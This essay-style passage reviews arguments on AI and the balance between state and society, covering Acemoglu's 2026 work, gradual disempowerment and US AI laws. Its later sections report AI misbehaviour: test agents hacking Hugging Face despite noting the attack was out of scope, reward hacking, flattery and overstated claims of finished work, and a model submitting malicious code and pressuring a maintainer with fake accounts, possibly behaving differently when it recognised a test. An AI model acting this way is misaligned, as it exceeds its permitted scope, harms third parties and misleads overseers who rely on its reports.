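**Official decisions.** The US tax agency's software audits many people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low earners, because their returns are simple enough for fixed rules to check. Black single mothers bear much of the burden of these audits. A more capable system could ignore trivial discrepancies and audit the complicated returns of the rich. But nobody can punish software for a bad decision, and if many agencies use the same model, one fault could cause harm in all of them.

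In some bureaucracies, officials who meet the public use their own judgement, while in others, which researchers call system-level bureaucracies, software makes routine decisions centrally. Bullock and colleagues imagine a single AGI system that runs copies of itself to do all of an agency's work. It could be fast and consistent, but whoever controlled it would control the whole agency, and there would be few officials left who might object to an order.

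**Democratic feedback.** A digital twin is an AI model of a citizen's political preferences that could vote or answer consultations on that person's behalf. Bullock and colleagues think it seems reasonable to use one as a proxy if it represents the person accurately in 99% of cases. Random errors in the other 1% would mostly cancel out, but errors that moved 1% of all votes from one candidate to the other would change the margin by two percentage points. Bullock and colleagues also worry that people who delegate their politics lose the chance to take part in it, which is a serious loss in corridor terms because opinions alone do not restrain a state.

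Bullock and colleagues want governments to adopt AGI and keep people in charge of it. Most of their proposals mainly address one danger, and several could worsen the other.

| Proposal | Danger it mainly reduces | Effect on the other danger |
|---|---|---|
| Use AGI to make agencies faster and more capable | Absent Leviathan | Worsens it, by making surveillance and control cheaper |
| Technology that protects personal data | Despotic Leviathan | Worsens it, by also hiding crime and tax evasion |
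| AI systems whose decisions people can inspect | Despotic Leviathan | Little effect |
| Human officials who oversee AI decisions | Despotic Leviathan | May worsen it, if agencies become slower than private rivals |
| Standards and competition law for private AI | Absent Leviathan | Standards may worsen it, if officials decide who can use AI |
| Online deliberation and digital twins | Despotic Leviathan, if citizens control them | May reduce it too, by making government more legitimate |

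Bullock and colleagues recognise the conflict over privacy, and suggest letting the authorities breach privacy under narrow, well-defined conditions. Someone outside government would then have to check that officials respect those conditions. The whole programme is weak on this point, because it relies more on governments and AI developers to restrain themselves than on an organised public to restrain them.

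### Centralised or widely spread AI

The same conflict arises over who should have powerful AI. Hammond supports open-source models, which anyone can download and run, as a check on monopoly by the state or a few large companies. But he warns that if these models spread dangerous abilities faster than defences improve, the disorder could bring about the AI Leviathan that open-source supporters fear. He wants to speed up defensive uses of AI rather than pause development.

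The outcome also depends on how much AI costs. Carvalho's *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) explores a deliberately bleak scenario in which the best AI remains expensive. In it, the US government funds the leading companies, limits competition between them and guards their secrets, until the industry merges with the security state. If AI turns out to be cheap, as the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 suggested, small organisations and even individuals could run their own. But a government worried about weapons might then restrict access, leaving a few companies in control of the market again.

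Wide access to AI does not automatically strengthen society, either. For the corridor, the number of people who have AI matters less than whether it helps them hold power to account. Acemoglu and Robinson judge a society's strength by whether people can solve collective action problems, and a million people with excellent AI assistants may still act separately. A union or local newspaper that uses AI to examine a ministry's accounts strengthens society without making the state less able to enforce the law. A criminal gang that uses the same software weakens the state without making anyone freer.

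### Where AI companies fit

AI companies do not fit easily into either the state or society, the two players in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. When Songhori asked language models to score the power of society, he included norms, associations, the press, protest and independent institutions in his definition, but did not mention companies.

Hammond effectively groups AI companies with society, since he expects private organisations to gain at the state's expense. In Carvalho's scenario they join the elite, and the Chinese firms that sell facial recognition to the police already fit that description. But Carvalho also gives them power of their own, because a company that controls the leading models could cut off individuals, firms or whole countries that displeased it.

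In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) count people, the state and enterprises as separate powers. They add certain advanced AI systems as a fourth because some systems already make consequential decisions, such as who gets a loan, with little human involvement. They do not mean that AI is conscious or a legal person. For now, the case for treating companies as a third power is stronger than the case for treating AI as a fourth, because companies own the systems and can change or withdraw them.

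Adding a third player changes the theory as well as the diagram, because any two of the three can join forces, much as Enkidu joined the king he was supposed to restrain. A strong AI industry might help society resist a despotic government or help that government dominate society, and knowing that the industry is strong isn't enough to predict which.

### Could the race continue without workers, soldiers and taxpayers?

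Hammond, Bullock and Krier mostly ask how AI would add to the power of the state or of private groups. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider how it could also take away power that citizens already have. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, they argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and fight. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse to obey. If AI did most of this work, elections might continue, but governments would have less reason to care about the voters.

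Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and so depend less on their people. Carvalho builds on Acemoglu and Robinson's earlier explanation of democracy, in which European elites gave up wealth and power because they feared riots and strikes. Workers whom employers no longer need cannot disrupt production by striking. Carvalho adds that as income tax receipts shrink, governments will have to make a deal with the AI industry for revenue, which would give the companies the influence over public spending that taxpayers once had.

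The contest model gives a rough idea of how this could affect the race between state and society. With the simulation's costs and an income of 1 at stake, two equally strong sides each invest 0.154 and lose 0.1 to wear. Suppose automation makes it harder for society to build its power, but not for the elite. If society's costs rise by more than about 54%, its investment falls below the 0.1 it loses to wear, so it weakens even when the two sides start out equal, and the inclusive outcome disappears.

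AI might also increase the income at stake. If it doubled that income, a society level with the state at full strength could keep its place at up to about three times the original costs. AI could also lower the costs of organising. Nobody has measured any of these effects, so the calculation shows only that the race could stop.

The researcher Tom Davidson gives the best reply to Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that wages would disappear, but argues that people would still own capital, AI could invest it for them, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned. He also argues that political leaders and company heads would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control, and that these leaders are few enough to coordinate. Davidson guesses that if AI reliably does what people intend, extreme concentration of power among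 a few people is about ten times more likely than all humans losing power.

This is a good argument against the claim that everyone would lose control, but it gives little reason to think that countries would stay in the corridor. Davidson agrees that states would lose their incentive to look after citizens, and that power could pass to a small group of owners, executives and officials. That would be enough to end liberty in Acemoglu and Robinson's sense. Taxing AI and sharing the money would keep people fed, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it would also give the state economic leverage over everyone who lived on the payments. Owning shares would protect people only partly, because owners rely on the state to enforce their property rights.

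Davidson also makes two more hopeful points. He suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests, which could make it much easier for ordinary people to watch the government and act together. He also expects that a gradual process would leave time to respond. Norway offers some support for this, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although it still needs its people to work and pay taxes. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, each year of automation would reduce the leverage people need to win new protections, so waiting for clear evidence could make the problem harder to fix.

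## Acemoglu on who should govern AI, 2026

Employers' need for workers is also central to Acemoglu's latest book. *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, published in August 2026, argues that liberal democracy did well after the Second World War because most people shared in its prosperity. Acemoglu told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that companies had to hire more people to make more cars, fridges and T-shirts, and had to pay workers more because democratic governments and unions kept companies from coercing or cheating them.

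Acemoglu argues that automation breaks this chain because a company can then expand without hiring. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, disagreed when he interviewed Acemoglu in July for *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (Conversations with Tyler, 2026). Cowen thinks automation created the link between mass production and prosperity. He added that workers' share of American income has fallen only from 62% to 60% if you count pay in company stock.

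Acemoglu replied that automation clearly lowers labour's share within firms and industries, though wages may rise or fall. In the post-war decades, other technologies created new tasks for displaced workers, and he says such tasks now account for 40 to 50% of the work Americans do. Employers also had a choice in how they automated. Japanese and South Korean car makers redesigned jobs when they brought in robots, and created tasks that American companies did not.

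Cowen's figure is a problem for the book. Two percentage points is a small loss compared with the political damage Acemoglu wants to explain, so his explanation depends heavily on who lost and where. He has better evidence on that question. He and Restrepo found that wages fell among people who did the jobs robots took over, such as welding and painting, and in the places where those people lived.

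### Working-class liberalism

Acemoglu considers himself a left liberal and blames left liberals for much of the crisis. As industry declined, educated professionals became more numerous and more powerful, and liberals gave them even more say. Cowen raised the view that this elite should decide as much policy as possible, while everyone else feels included enough not to bring the system down. Acemoglu replied that Cowen had summarised what went wrong.

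His alternative is what he calls working-class liberalism. He defines the working class as everyone who lives mainly on earnings from work, including electricians, office staff and, as a borderline case, tenured professors. He wants liberals to protect people from domination by anyone much more powerful, as well as from state interference. On social media, for example, he would let individuals say whatever they liked but regulate the algorithms that companies use to spread it, and he would prefer feeds that show friends' posts in chronological order.

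Acemoglu wants "pro-worker AI", which gives people information and expertise so that they can do new or more sophisticated things. When Cowen asked what a regulator would do about it, Acemoglu said he had never wanted a regulator to decide which AI qualifies. He said change has to start with the aspirations of technology companies and entrepreneurs, with public policy in a supporting role. This remedy is surprisingly gentle compared with *Power and Progress*, which he co-wrote and which called for organised opposition to those in charge.

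Reviewers on the left saw a similar gap. Gerard Di Trolio, in Jacobin's *The Call for Working-Class Liberalism Is Coming From Inside the House* (2026), takes the book's case for renewing institutions seriously but wants a fuller account of class, war and worker organisation. Wang Yilin is harsher in *工人阶级自由主义* ("Working-Class Liberalism"), a 2026 essay for the Chinese magazine *Dushu*. Acemoglu hopes that citizens can reach agreement through deliberative democracy, discussing a question before deciding it. Wang objects that discussion requires substantial resources, that people's understanding is limited and that participants have unequal power. Workers won past gains through struggle and bargaining strength, which have weakened since the 1980s.

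Wang concludes that reform without revolution cannot work, but Sweden in the 1930s is a good reason to doubt that. Still, Acemoglu cannot easily dismiss Wang's point about struggle, because he makes it himself. *The Narrow Corridor* credits suffragettes who broke the law with winning British women the vote, and a deliberative forum would have been a poor substitute for their campaign.

*The Economist* attacked Acemoglu in August 2026 in *The world's most influential economist is oddly unconvincing*. The economics blogger Maia Mindel writes in *Extraordinary Machine* (2026) that the magazine criticises his work on AI and finds his work on institutions empirically shoddy and theoretically imprecise. Mindel takes Acemoglu's side overall but shares the doubts about the 2001 paper with Johnson and Robinson that made his name, because its results depend heavily on how the three filled gaps in poor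 data. Those doubts affect his economic history, but his claims about AI rest on other evidence. Alberto Garzón also defends him in Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers' Interests Is Heresy* (2026), but complains that his proposals are too vague.

### The forecast of small gains

Acemoglu's 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* also estimated that AI would raise GDP by 1.1 to 1.6% over ten years and productivity by about 0.05% a year, according to a passage from *MIT Technology Review* quoted by Greenspun (2025) in *A Nobel laureate on the economics of artificial intelligence*. Acemoglu took other researchers' figures for the jobs AI would affect and calculated the likely savings.

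He told Cowen he would now raise the numbers "a little bit, but not radically". The models had improved faster than he expected, but the applications that would let ordinary companies use them had developed slowly. He thought AI agents might change that within two or three years. Cowen suggested that AI could add half a percentage point a year, ten times the 2024 figure. Acemoglu said that would be amazing, and predicted one or two years of very rapid growth in an otherwise slower decade.

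The forecast now depends on how quickly companies reorganise, which is much harder to infer from a benchmark. Acemoglu's political argument doesn't depend on an economic boom, because software that monitors workers or replaces them cheaply can shift power while adding very little to output.

### Democracy or technocracy

In the autumn of 2026 Acemoglu posted daily questions about AI on Twitter, and Joshua Gans replied to each. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) collects all seven exchanges. In the one on technocracy, Acemoglu notes that the public hears both that AI will transform jobs, science, politics and daily life, and that something so important and risky should be left to experts, perhaps including some regulators. He finds these claims hard to reconcile in a democracy. If AI is even half as important as people say, he argues, democratic institutions should decide its direction.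 He then sets out four arguments for leaving it to the experts and finds much in them unconvincing.

One objection is that polarisation has left democracies unable to make decisions about how to govern AI. Acemoglu answers that societies can overcome polarisation, and that a big challenge sometimes brings them together. In his work with Robinson, the pressure of war united the Swiss cantons, but it also helped Prussia's ruler break the power of the Estates.

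Another is that AI is too complex for most citizens to contribute much, even on what they want from it. Acemoglu told Cowen that he values expertise, but that Europe and the United States have produced a technocracy that is insular, overconfident and condescending. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), he also asks whose objectives an "aligned" AI is supposed to serve, which technical training doesn't settle. Gans agrees with this much. He writes that staff at AI companies choose what a model learns to pursue, and so impose their choices on everyone else. He mentions the historian Jill Lepore's complaint that Anthropic wrote a constitution for its AI without a public convention.

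Acemoglu does not share some people's trust in competition, whether between companies or between the United States and China, to steer AI in a good direction. He sees rivals who each hope to take the whole market, and he welcomed the admission by some of the companies' own safety researchers that the race is irresponsible. Competition can punish a company whose customers are free to leave, but it does much less for a call-centre worker, because the customer is the worker's employer.

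In the same essay, Acemoglu responds to the remaining argument, that today's AI leaders are ethical enough to be trusted within the limits that competition sets. He points out that their wealth and political influence have grown enormously, and that their interests differ from those of American workers, let alone of people in poor countries. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) had already warned in *How AI Fails Us* that the dominant vision of AI tends to concentrate decisions in "an engineering elite".

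His case is strongest on what AI should be for. A parliament can decide whether it wants software to replace teachers or to help them. But it is badly placed to judge whether a particular method of monitoring an AI agent works, and will need experts for that.

### What voters and legislators did

The American midterm elections of November 2026 offer some evidence on whether voters can take part in governing AI. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and AI was a newly prominent issue. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale (2026) describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres. Voters can have views on these issues without understanding how neural networks work.

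But according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026), AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The article also reported that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups in favour of AI safety did well, which counts against the fear that the companies can buy the result. Strong federal legislation has become much more likely, according to the article, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

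Some states had already legislated. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report critical incidents. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. Its law is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

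These laws are decent evidence that elected bodies can regulate a technology most of their members could not build. They also show that legislators and experts can divide the work, since a legislature can order an audit and leave specialists to carry it out. But the laws deal with safety and disclosure, and none of the duties they impose affects the choice Acemoglu cares about most, which is whether companies design AI to replace people or to make them more capable.

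*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) would give citizens a more direct part. It proposes that an assembly representing humanity's diversity, independent of both AI companies and national governments, set the pace of the most advanced AI. Its members could have time to learn, which would answer the complaint about ignorance. But because the assembly would be independent of governments, none would be obliged to carry out its decisions, and it would need the support of an organised public before anyone had to follow them.

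### Distorted intelligence

In his September essay on whose objectives AI should serve, Acemoglu also blames the misbehavior of AI systems on their training. The essay came after AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as CBS News reported in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* (2026). Industry leaders responded by calling for slower AI development because they feared AI that was both very powerful and out of line with human goals. Acemoglu sees no compelling evidence that better trained and monitored models would escape human control.

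AI companies train models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The measures include user approval, time spent with the product, simple tasks completed and results on standard tests. A model trained hard on these measures may flatter the user, cheat on the test or sound confident when it is wrong. Acemoglu calls the result distorted intelligence and finds traces of it in the Hugging Face breach. The agents' reasoning log included a note that the attack was outside the intended scope, followed by "task impossible, peers doing it" as a reason to carry on.

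Researchers already call much of this reward hacking. Rogero (2026) explains in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that a user's rating is a proxy for a helpful conversation, and a passed test is a proxy for working code, so a system can score well without doing what anyone wanted. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, AI models also oversell sloppy work and claim to have finished when they have not. This happens mostly on hard tasks that a program cannot easily check, where one would expect a narrow measure to fail.

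Companies train one large model for coding, then for legal work, then for advanced mathematics, each time adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine everything it does. Acemoglu suspects that the damage builds up because each round fits the model too closely to a new measure and distorts its performance elsewhere. If he is right, the result is "a brittle house of cards" that becomes more likely to malfunction as people demand more of it. He accepts that nobody can know for sure with models this complex and opaque.

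Gans objects that a system can be superintelligent and distorted at the same time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known example is a machine told to make paperclips, which becomes superintelligent and wipes out humanity in pursuit of that goal. Gans is right, and a distorted goal is more dangerous in a capable machine than in a weak one. The Hugging Face breach supports him, because breaking into another company's systems takes skill.

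### Is it a house of cards?

Two events from the second half of 2026 bear on the word "brittle". In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This is about as demanding a task as a model can be given, and one false step would have invalidated the proof. Still, mathematics is the subject best suited to this kind of training, because a proof checker measures almost exactly what mathematicians want, so the model gains little by cheating.

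The other event occurred in July 2026, during a test that the UK AI Security Institute (2026) describes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute ran the test with internet access on and the cyber safeguards off, and says no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the attack rate did not fall, although the model often answered, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

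That is bad conduct carried out competently. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but if every round of training made the structure less stable, one would expect them to attack more often. Their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the test.

Acemoglu has a better image in the same essay, a car with an impressive engine but faulty steering and brakes. It fits both events. A brittle system would tend to break down before anyone could rely on it for much, which would be somewhat reassuring, but a fast car with bad brakes gives no such warning.

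### Walls around AI

Acemoglu proposes simpler measures that are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined domains such as legal work. Gans compares this to the walls laboratories put around dangerous pathogens. He thinks it could probably be done, but that people would then never have found most of their current uses for AI, and only a few would be able to experiment. He notes that Acemoglu himself laments this kind of top-down engineering in his book when governments apply it to people. Gans would rather deal with harms as they appear, though he admits to a bias because a cautious regulator would surely rule out the AI start-up he is involved with. He argues that people have learned to live with other people's distortions and can do the same with AI's.

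This is more relaxed than what Gans had written six weeks earlier. In *It's worse* (2026), he recalled that he had always wanted to wait for evidence of serious harm and then really act. He decided that the Hugging Face breach was that evidence, and added that there were no good options. Learning from mistakes works when the mistakes are small enough to recover from, and by his own August account, it was no longer safe to assume they would be.

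Whether confining AI to specialised uses would concentrate power depends on whether the applications run on many small models or on a large general one. If many organisations built small models for law, medicine or accounting from good specialist data, power would spread out, and Acemoglu told Cowen that he wants this kind of decentralisation. But in his essay he calls another arrangement more realistic, in which specialised applications use only some of the abilities of a large general model. The companies that own such models today would keep the full version, and everyone else would get only the part that fits the permitted use. Whoever decided which uses were permitted would also have a good deal of power.

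Cowen asked why Acemoglu worries about centralisation when anyone can download open models, many of them Chinese, that are perhaps nine months behind the best. Acemoglu said he goes back and forth. He gave a probability of about 30%, a figure he admitted making up, that model developers will lose out because copying is so easy, and that the profits will go to chip makers or to companies that build applications. Otherwise he expects the winner-take-all race to continue. His answer covered profits and market power, but not Hammond's worry that open models could spread the ability to do serious harm.

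The proposal for walls makes that omission more important. Once a model is on someone else's computer, nobody can restrict it to legal work, and its new owner can retrain it. To enforce the walls, a government would have to control who may release a general model and perhaps who may run one. Acemoglu has not explained who would oversee the government while it did so.
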